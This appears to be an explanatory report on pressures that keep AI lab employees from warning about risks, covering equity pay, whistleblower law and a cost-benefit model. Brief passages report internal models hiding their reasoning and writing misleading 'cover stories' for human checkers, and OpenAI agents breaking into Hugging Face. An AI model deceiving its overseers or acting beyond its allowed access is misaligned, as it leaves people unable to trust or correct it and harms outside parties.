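# Why AI lab employees may not warn: pressures of money, career, immigration status and loyalty

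## Warnings from inside AI companies and the question of unused rights

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People who work at these companies can learn of a danger months before a regulator or an outside researcher does. A warning is an employee's report of such a danger to anyone, whether a manager, the board, a government office, an outside expert or a newspaper. The law forbids employers to punish employees for some warnings, which are called protected disclosures. An employer who dislikes an unprotected warning may respond with retaliation, which ranges from dismissal to quietly leaving the employee off the next good project.

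Employees who have a right to report may not use it. An engineer with most of her savings in company shares, or with a visa that depends on the job, may read the statute, believe it protects her, and still keep quiet.

### What staff can see

Insiders know more than the public partly because labs train, test and use models in-house before releasing them, if they release them at all. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Sources also described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the humans checking it, which nobody could have learned from the public products. However, the sources were anonymous,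 some worked outside the two companies, and "many employees" is not a specific number. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

Staff also know how much testing was done and whether anyone had time to do it properly. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an example in a 2024 statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) included in *OpenAI #8*. Hilton said that OpenAI had a thorough written framework for handling dangerous capabilities, but that commercial pressure might leave the teams applying it too little time. Outsiders can read the framework, but they have no good way to tell whether the company is following it.

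### Forms a warning can take

The easiest way to warn is to tell a superior, but this leaves almost no trace, and a count of public warnings would miss it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, told chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree and nothing much changed. The stakes were higher in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives had replied that tests must move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who relied on the New York Times. According to the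 lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier inquiry in August.

An employee can also bypass managers and take a concern to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo about weak security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, citing a leak of information. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that it fired him rather than warning him because of the memo. This is only his account, though Mowshowitz had seen no denial when he wrote about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up anonymous hotlines.

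The rules on talking to people outside the company are less clear, because consulting outside experts is part of some employees' jobs. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) point out that Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They also report Balesni's claim that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The three commentators help AI whistleblowers, as a job or a cause, so they are hardly neutral, and OpenAI has published no evidence that would settle the dispute.

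Some employees warn publicly, often when they resign. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that a cluster of safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices. People who have quit can no longer be dismissed, so resignations are a poor guide to whether protections against dismissal work.

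### Salary, equity and the difference a listing makes

Labs pay their staff in salary and equity, meaning shares or rights whose value is tied to the shares. Employees usually earn equity in stages by staying at the company. It comes mostly as stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance, or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once the employee has met certain conditions, such as a period of service.

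OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. For Anthropic, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) uses the company's prospectus to value options over 1.77 billion shares and restricted units for another 1.03 billion. At the listing price of $83, they come to about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee for some 5,300 employees.

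The $43.9 million figure is an average, and there may be no employee who holds close to that amount. The prospectus gives no breakdown by person, and early staff presumably hold far more than recent hires. None of the restricted units in the total had met their service condition. Option holders must also pay an average of $2.91 per share to exercise their options, and the total leaves out tax. Still, even a small fraction of the average would be a lot of money to put at risk.

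How much of their equity an employee can spend depends on whether the company is private or listed. Private shares have no public market, so holders generally sell when the company arranges or permits it, while listed shares trade on an exchange at the day's price. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

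Employees may not be able to sell all their shares as soon as their company lists. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). Before the listing, the company had considered making all employees sell on preset schedules, a practice normally limited to top executives and certain finance and legal staff, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO*. OpenAI is still private and now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, an OpenAI employee considering a warning also has to consider who controls the next chance to sell shares.

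### The 2024 letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names and six stayed anonymous. Six of the eight former employees signed by name. Of the five who still worked at a lab, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did, and all four who were still at OpenAI withheld their names. This is the pattern one would expect if people mostly feared their present employer, though thirteen people are too few to prove much, and some may have had ordinary reasons for avoiding the press.

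The signers argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how good their safeguards are and how likely various harms are. They said the companies have only weak duties to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Staff are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone but the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it focuses on illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signers was not illegal. "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation," they added, and pointed to past cases across the industry.

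They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk (a non-disparagement agreement), and not to punish critics through equity they have already earned.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
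4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first request came about because the press had just exposed the exit agreements that OpenAI presented to departing staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board-level safety committee.

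Most of the argument was about the fourth request. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which he called "obviously crazy". He said staff had always been free to voice worries about AI risk in public, with lab leaders' support, as long as they kept confidences. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting colleagues who might block a launch or criticise it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that teams there had sought her out to discuss launches, knowing she might delay them. Achiam meant his prediction as an objection to the letter, but it also describes a consequence of warning that the law can't easily prevent, because even if a court reinstates an employee, it can't make her colleagues confide in her.

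Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* is more sceptical and finds the accusations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Most OpenAI staff seemed content. The piece also allows for the signers' explanation that their agreements forbade them to say more. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the signers were barred from speaking or had little to report.

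### The argument and what would count against it

The case for expecting unused rights has four premises:

1. Some staff at frontier labs know of serious risks.
2. They have rights to report some of those risks.
3. Using such a right brings private costs that the right does not repay.
4. These costs are large enough to change what staff do.

Some AI company employees with a serious concern they could lawfully report keep it to themselves because of what they would lose by reporting it, so their reporting rights go underused. When people stay silent because they expect punishment, this is a chilling effect, and it can happen even if no one is actually punished.

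The claim that staff know of serious risks is the easiest to accept after the Hugging Face break-in. The claim about rights was weaker in 2024 than it is now, since California, for one, has protected some reports of catastrophic risk by statute. The argument depends mostly on the claims about what staff could lose by warning, and any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

Warning would leave employees no worse off if those who warned generally kept their jobs, continued to be promoted and found new work easily, or if the law promptly and fully restored whatever they lost. Some evidence suggests that this is the case. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes top researchers as so scarce that they criticise company strategy openly and sometimes win. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political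 group that some of them had attacked, and several Anthropic employees endorsed Coxon's criticisms without leaving. But that leverage belongs to people whom rivals would hire immediately, and a junior engineer may have none. Curi also cites the three dismissals at OpenAI as a sign that this leverage is limited.

These pressures might also be real and still not affect whether employees warn. It would be evidence of this if staff with a great deal to lose warned as readily as comparable staff with little to lose, if employees stayed just as silent after a company removed a particular threat, or if people who kept quiet gave other reasons for doing so. One person's refusal to be silenced would not be enough. Kokotajlo refused to sign his exit papers when he believed he would lose his equity by refusing, but his case doesn't show how many others the same threat silenced.

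Not every public statement tests the claim, either. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed. Employees take much less risk when they publicly agree with their bosses than when they contradict them. The anonymous sources who spoke to Mills raise a different complication. People afraid to use a formal right may go to a reporter instead, so a right can go unused even when employees have not stayed silent.

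An employee may stay silent for at least three reasons: she has no right to report what she knows, she has the right but is afraid to use it, or she has nothing she wishes to report. Only fear supports the argument above. A missing right calls for new law, and having nothing to report calls for no remedy. All three reasons appear in the case of the 2024 letter. Its signers complained that the law did not cover lawful but dangerous conduct, and some of them feared retaliation. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed because he wanted the right to exist.

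Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded the evaluation group METR, signed an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty under the clause never affected her decisions. Yet she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise labs honestly beyond a small circle. In her experience, the stronger pressures were confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power to make life harder for critics and their collaborators, and a wish to remain a neutral expert rather than an advocate.

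## What the law protects and what it gives back

An AI company employee's right to report a danger depends on where she works, what her job is, what she saw and whom she tells. California has a new statute that covers reports of catastrophic AI risk and an older one that covers reports of lawbreaking in general. Federal securities law covers reports of fraud on investors, and the EU and the UK have broad whistleblower laws. The last row of the table describes a bill that has not become law.

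| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | What a punished employee can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53's other duties | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to investigate | Legal fees, a temporary court order during the case, remedies under other state laws |
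| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, legal fees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Securities, shareholder, bank, mail or wire fraud | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Whatever makes the employee "whole", including reinstatement, back pay and legal costs |
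| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company, public authorities, in limited cases the public | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
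| UK employment law | Employees and other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to anyone's health or safety, cover-ups | The employer, a lawyer, a listed regulator, in limited cases others | Compensation without a cap, sometimes reinstatement |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger; security holes | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs |

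### California's two statutes

SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to what the signers of the 2024 letter wanted, but it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

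The statute also protects few people. An engineer who works on training speed and discovers a danger is probably not covered, because managing such risks isn't her job. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Luskin criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), but counted the secure reporting channel and the mandatory workplace notices as progress.

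Everyone else relies on section 1102.5. According to LawAI, a legal research group, it protects public and private employees who report violations of law to a government agency or inside the company. SB 53 makes this older right more useful because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, so any California employee can report it under section 1102.5, whatever her job.

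It is too early to know how often staff report under SB 53. The state keeps their reports out of public records, and the attorney general will not start producing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

### Securities law and the rule against gags

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, describe staff trying to fit safety concerns into laws meant to protect investors. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC, the US markets regulator, partly on the theory that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this theory would not apply to a company that had made no such commitments.

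Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to listed companies. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, the act has protected its staff if they report suspected fraud on shareholders. A listed company also makes many statements about risk that an insider can compare with what she sees at work. OpenAI's staff won't have the same protection until OpenAI lists.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, so a company can break it just by having staff sign an agreement that restricts such reporting, even if it never retaliates against anyone. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. They also cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability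 Office, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when courts wouldn't enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

The SEC's rule might not cover an agreement that bars employees from warning another agency about a dangerous model. SB 53 fills part of this gap by forbidding frontier developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

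### Europe and Britain

The EU directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The act obliges makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a grave danger can be a reportable breach. UK law protects workers even when no one has broken a law, provided they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. These rules help staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters far more than a researcher with a Californian contract.

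### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, listed no action by mid-2026 beyond referral to a committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote.

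Whistleblower protection has not been central to the wider debate. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations called for binding safety standards and independent audits as a minimum (ARI, 2026). They listed whistleblower protections among the other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

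The broader frontier AI bills protect employees unevenly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan's office promised in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state protections against retaliation into national standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft weaker than California's law because it would not require companies to tell staff about their rights or give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

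In July the two sponsors turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act but left out the whistleblower section. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls this odd, since the bill would create a confidential channel for any employee to report an incident, with nothing to stop the company from firing her afterwards.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which now has two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three on testing, liability and the power to block models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, promises safety frameworks and incident reports but doesn't mention whistleblowers. A press release is poor evidence of what a bill leaves out, so the bill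 may still protect them from retaliation, but the sponsors are clearly not advertising that protection.

### A grave risk that breaks no law

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case. A company's new model can, with a little jailbreaking (tricking it past its safeguards), plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds flimsy safeguards and publicly misrepresents its test results. An employee tells a government agency in confidence, and the company fires her. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that she would have any legal recourse.

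SB 53 has since improved her position, though perhaps not by enough. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so she would have to argue that the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The attacks would also have to happen without meaningful human oversight, but someone may well be directing the jailbroken model. She has a better claim if the company lied about following its published safety framework, because that breaks SB 53 and she may report it whatever her job. If the company took the risk without saying anything false, California law might not protect her report.

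Her protection would vary among other states. Wilson and colleagues note that New York protects reports of serious and specific risks to public health or safety. Forty-four states have a "public policy" exception that limits dismissals, but courts there have required the employee to identify a specific statutory violation.

Grassley's bill would close much of this gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific danger". But the employee must report a failure to "appropriately respond" to that danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that the employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The bill doesn't define "appropriately respond", and the phrase has no settled meaning in federal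 whistleblower law. Gitau and colleagues come from two groups that campaign for stronger protections, but their reading here follows closely from the bill's wording.

### A report to a private safety organisation

A researcher who isn't sure how to interpret an alarming test result may want to ask an expert at an outside evaluation group before going to a regulator. American law gives her almost no protection for doing so. SB 53 lists the people she may tell, and private organisations aren't among them. Section 1102.5 protects only disclosures to government bodies and people inside the company. Bullock and Arnold expect that Grassley's bill would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

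The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or an attorney, or in a court filing under seal, but only if her sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect her if she discloses a secret to warn about a danger that is legal. Her own lawyer is therefore the safest outsider to consult. She can also ask an outside expert a question that reveals nothing confidential, and the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative runs an anonymous service for this called Third Opinion. For some concerns, though, the expert would need to see the confidential details.

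EU and UK law protect disclosure to outsiders in more cases. The EU directive protects public disclosure if an earlier report to the authorities produced no proper action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or achieve little. Its recitals mention civil society organisations among the possible recipients. In the UK, an employee can go to an outside body if, for example, she has already told her employer and going further is reasonable in the circumstances. Neither the EU nor the UK gives employees a general licence to share a lab's secrets with experts they trust.

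Gitau and colleagues point out that outside evaluators often test a lab's models under a partnership between organisations. Such an evaluator is neither the lab's employee nor its contractor, so Grassley's bill would probably not cover her if she revealed that the lab had reported the results selectively.

An employee's report to the attorney general is protected, but if she also sends documents to a safety group, she gives the company a lawful ground for dismissing her. It can be hard for outsiders to tell a dismissal for sharing documents from retaliation for a protected report, as OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals show. The company attributed them to mishandled information.

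### A dismissal with another stated reason

Few employers would say in a dismissal letter that they fired someone for reporting them, so claims often depend on the employer's motive. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

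SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley split the burden of proof between the employee and the company, and Grassley's bill would start the same way. The employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, even if it wasn't the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

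California also has a separate law, SB 497, that Gitau and colleagues would like Congress to copy. If an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to rebut that presumption. An executive fired within weeks of complaining would fall inside the window, but the presumption would help her only if her complaint was protected. A danger to children can be grave without threatening 50 lives at once, so she would probably need to have reasonably believed that the launch would break some law.

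The EU directive helps employees more at this stage. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. UK law helps employees less in dismissal cases, because whistleblowing must have been the main reason for the dismissal.

None of these rules gives an employee the evidence she needs. The company holds the performance reviews and the managers' messages, and many of the witnesses still work there.

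### Years of waiting

Retaliation claims can be slow even under a law written for a dangerous industry such as aviation. John Barnett reported safety problems at Boeing and brought a retaliation claim. Wilson and colleagues recount that federal investigators spent nearly four years on it, and that three more years passed before Barnett's deposition, during which he died by suicide.

Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses delay by letting an employee take the case to federal court if the Labor Department reaches no final decision within 180 days. But by 2010 the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress then amended the law to cover subsidiaries. AI employees would face a similar risk from how judges interpret untested words in SB 53, such as "responsible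 for."

SB 53 has a stronger remedy for delay, because a covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order while her case is pending. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If courts use this power to keep people in their jobs, it could help them more than a large award years later.

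### Back pay and lost equity

The standard remedies suit a worker who lives on a salary. Back pay replaces the wages she lost after her dismissal, reinstatement returns her to the job, and an award of legal fees keeps her from having to spend what she wins on lawyers. But lab employees receive much of their pay in equity, which the statutes barely address.

Under SB 53, a loss in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage, so a fall in a share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold. This rule doesn't affect what a dismissed employee can recover.

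Gitau and colleagues think Grassley's bill would probably let an employee reclaim vested shares that the company took away. Unvested equity is a harder case. They think the bill would probably count it towards back pay or damages, but the case law is thin and contested. Some courts have allowed employees to recover lost stock options as damages, while others have treated such losses as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California appeal court held that stock options are not "wages" under the state's Labor Code. That ruling doesn't bind a federal court deciding what "back pay" means in a federal statute, but employers could still cite it. Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement to make the employee whole is broader, and so a better basis for claiming equity.

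Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing median pay for Anthropic engineers of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer earns that amount, half in cash and half in shares, and wins her case two years after her dismissal without having found other work. She has lost $557,000 in cash, so double back pay that left out equity would give her about $1.1 million. If the shares had tripled in the meantime, the equity she missed would be worth about $1.7 million and her total loss would be about $2.2 million, twice the award. If the court included the equity in back pay at its original value, the doubled award would roughly cover her loss.

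The date a court uses to value equity can therefore matter as much as whether the equity counts, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill specifies one. A private company can argue that nobody knows what its shares are worth. Anthropic has largely been unable to argue this since its shares began trading, though a court would still have to decide how long the employee would have stayed.

Other losses are harder to value in money. Grassley's bill would forbid blacklisting, but a court could do little about an employer's lukewarm reference or a friend who stops calling.

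### What the labs promise in writing

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked labs about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs were public. Anthropic and xAI had policies but kept them private, although Anthropic expected to share more soon. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer.

Some of the companies' written promises go beyond the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said their policies cover credible safety concerns, including the loss of control over a model, even if these may not involve breaking a specific rule. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs also cover misleading statements to regulators or the public about AI capabilities. xAI's policy covered only violations of law. All four companies accepted reports made in good faith, without requiring certainty, and said their investigators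 could examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval.

In their answers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each claimed to fully protect staff who turn to external parties when internal channels fail. The institute's examples of such parties included journalists and civil-society groups, but the wording OpenAI quoted in support protects disclosures to government agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". An employee who relied on that wording to approach a private safety group would be taking a serious risk.

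The policies were weakest on what happens after retaliation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described penalties for people who retaliate, but none of the four labs had written down a concrete remedy for the victim, such as compensation, reinstatement or a transfer. Only three answers addressed deadlines for handling a report, and two of those did not commit to any.

The labs described their own policies, so the survey doesn't show how they treat employees who use them. SB 53 now makes some of these policies mandatory for large developers in California. They must run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

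### The case for narrow rights

Labs have good reasons to want some limits. Bullock and Arnold, who support Grassley's bill, warn that a very broad law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. A leak could also endanger the public. An employee who published the details of how a model helps build a biological weapon would spread the danger she meant to warn about, and one who described a hole in a lab's security might help someone steal the model.

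Lawmakers can protect employees who warn while restricting who receives the warning. SB 53 does this, and it requires officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before they pass a report on. OnLabor, a labour law blog, prefers Grassley's bill because it would protect more people and more kinds of disclosure while guarding employers' legitimate interests.

Wilson and colleagues think companies exaggerate the conflict between whistleblowing and trade secrets. They argue that the finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret even if the training method is, and they know of few whistleblowers who have revealed trade secrets. The small number of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the law already deters such disclosures and there might be more of them under a looser rule.

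Sending every warning to officials works only if they can understand it, and Wilson and colleagues themselves describe a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure of unclassified information if earlier reports had brought no adequate action, if the danger were imminent and serious, or if using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. A researcher who only wanted a second opinion on a puzzling test result would usually meet none of those conditions.

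## How an employee weighs the cost of warning

An engineer with a legal right to report a danger still has to decide whether reporting is worth what it may cost her. A simple model of the decision helps to show which parts of it the law can change. In the model, she warns if

worth of the warning + reward > p × (L − r × D) + C

The worth of the warning is its importance to her multiplied by the chance that it changes anything. Importance here means the largest sum she would give up to be sure of averting the danger. The reward is any payment she expects for warning, and it is usually zero. The right-hand side is what she expects warning to cost her:

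- p is the chance that her employer retaliates.
- L is what retaliation would cost her in pay, equity and future earnings, minus what she would earn elsewhere.
- r is the chance that, after retaliation, she brings a claim and wins it.
- D is what a successful claim pays.
- C is what she bears even if nobody retaliates, such as stress, lost evenings and awkwardness with colleagues.

After retaliation, she recovers an average of r × D through the law, so her remaining loss is L − r × D. The model multiplies this loss by p because she suffers it only if the company retaliates. C is outside the bracket because she bears it whether or not the company retaliates. *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, a report on whistleblowers' experiences, also counts time and intangible losses separately from reduced earnings.

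All of these numbers reflect what she believes. An engineer who wrongly thinks she has no claim sets r at zero and acts as if the statute didn't exist. One who wrongly thinks her managers are vindictive stays quiet even if they would have thanked her.

A legal right mainly affects r and D. It can also lower p if managers hold back for fear of a lawsuit, and a court order that keeps her in her job during the case lowers L. If the law provides a channel to an official who can act, her warning is more likely to change something. But a right has little effect on C, and it leaves most of L in place unless and until she wins.

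### A worked example

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab puts the chance of retaliation at 0.6 and her loss at $2,000,000, much of it unvested equity. She thinks she would have a 0.3 chance of winning a claim, which would pay $400,000. These numbers are illustrative.

On average she would recover 0.3 × $400,000, or $120,000, by suing, which leaves a loss of $1,880,000. Multiplying by 0.6 gives an expected loss of $1,128,000 before C. Without the right to sue, the expected loss would be $1,200,000, so the right lowers it by only 6%.

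If she thinks her warning has a one-in-ten chance of changing anything, she will warn only if averting the danger is worth more than $11.28 million to her. With a one-in-two chance, the threshold drops to about $2.26 million. A company can therefore encourage warnings by visibly acting on them, without changing anyone's legal position.

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

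| Change | Expected loss before C | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,128,000 | |
| p falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | $564,000 | $564,000 |
| L falls from $2,000,000 to $1,000,000 | $528,000 | $600,000 |
| r rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | $1,056,000 | $72,000 |
| D rises from $400,000 to $800,000 | $1,056,000 | $72,000 |

The chance of retaliation and the size of the loss matter far more here than the chance of winning or the size of the award. Even if she were certain to win, she would expect to lose $960,000, because the award covers only a fifth of her loss. Each extra dollar of award adds only 18 cents to its expected value, because she collects it only if the company retaliates and she then wins.

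This ranking holds only if the award is small compared with the loss. If D were the full $2,000,000, doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut her expected loss from $840,000 to $480,000, and if she were certain to win, it would be zero. Making claims easier to win helps much more when courts include lost equity in the award.

The law may help her more by discouraging retaliation than by compensating her for it. If the threat of a lawsuit lowered p from 0.6 to 0.51, that would help her about as much as being certain to win one.

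L probably varies more between employees than the other terms do. If a rival would hire an employee within weeks on similar terms, so that L was only $400,000, the same award would leave her with an expected loss of $168,000. A colleague with the same rights and conscience but no such offer faces an expected loss almost seven times as high.

The model treats a 60% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1.2 million, but someone whose shares are most of her savings might pay more than $1.2 million to avoid the gamble. It also leaves out delay, and an award that arrives in five years can't cover next month's rent. Both simplifications make the expected loss look smaller than it would feel to most employees.

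### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

Nobody has good figures for p or L at AI companies, but researchers have studied whistleblowers in other industries. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. For each case, they read interviews and news reports and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what followed.

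Employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases. The lower figure includes only cases with clear evidence, and the upper one also includes cases where the evidence was unclear. Between 20 and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57%, made little or no difference to 23 to 40%, and helped 17 to 30%.

The sample includes only people who spoke out and became well known for it, and Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Beri and Baker think the share is probably higher among whistleblowers in general, because a named person makes a better news story.

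Other samples show even more retaliation. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed each one. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't."

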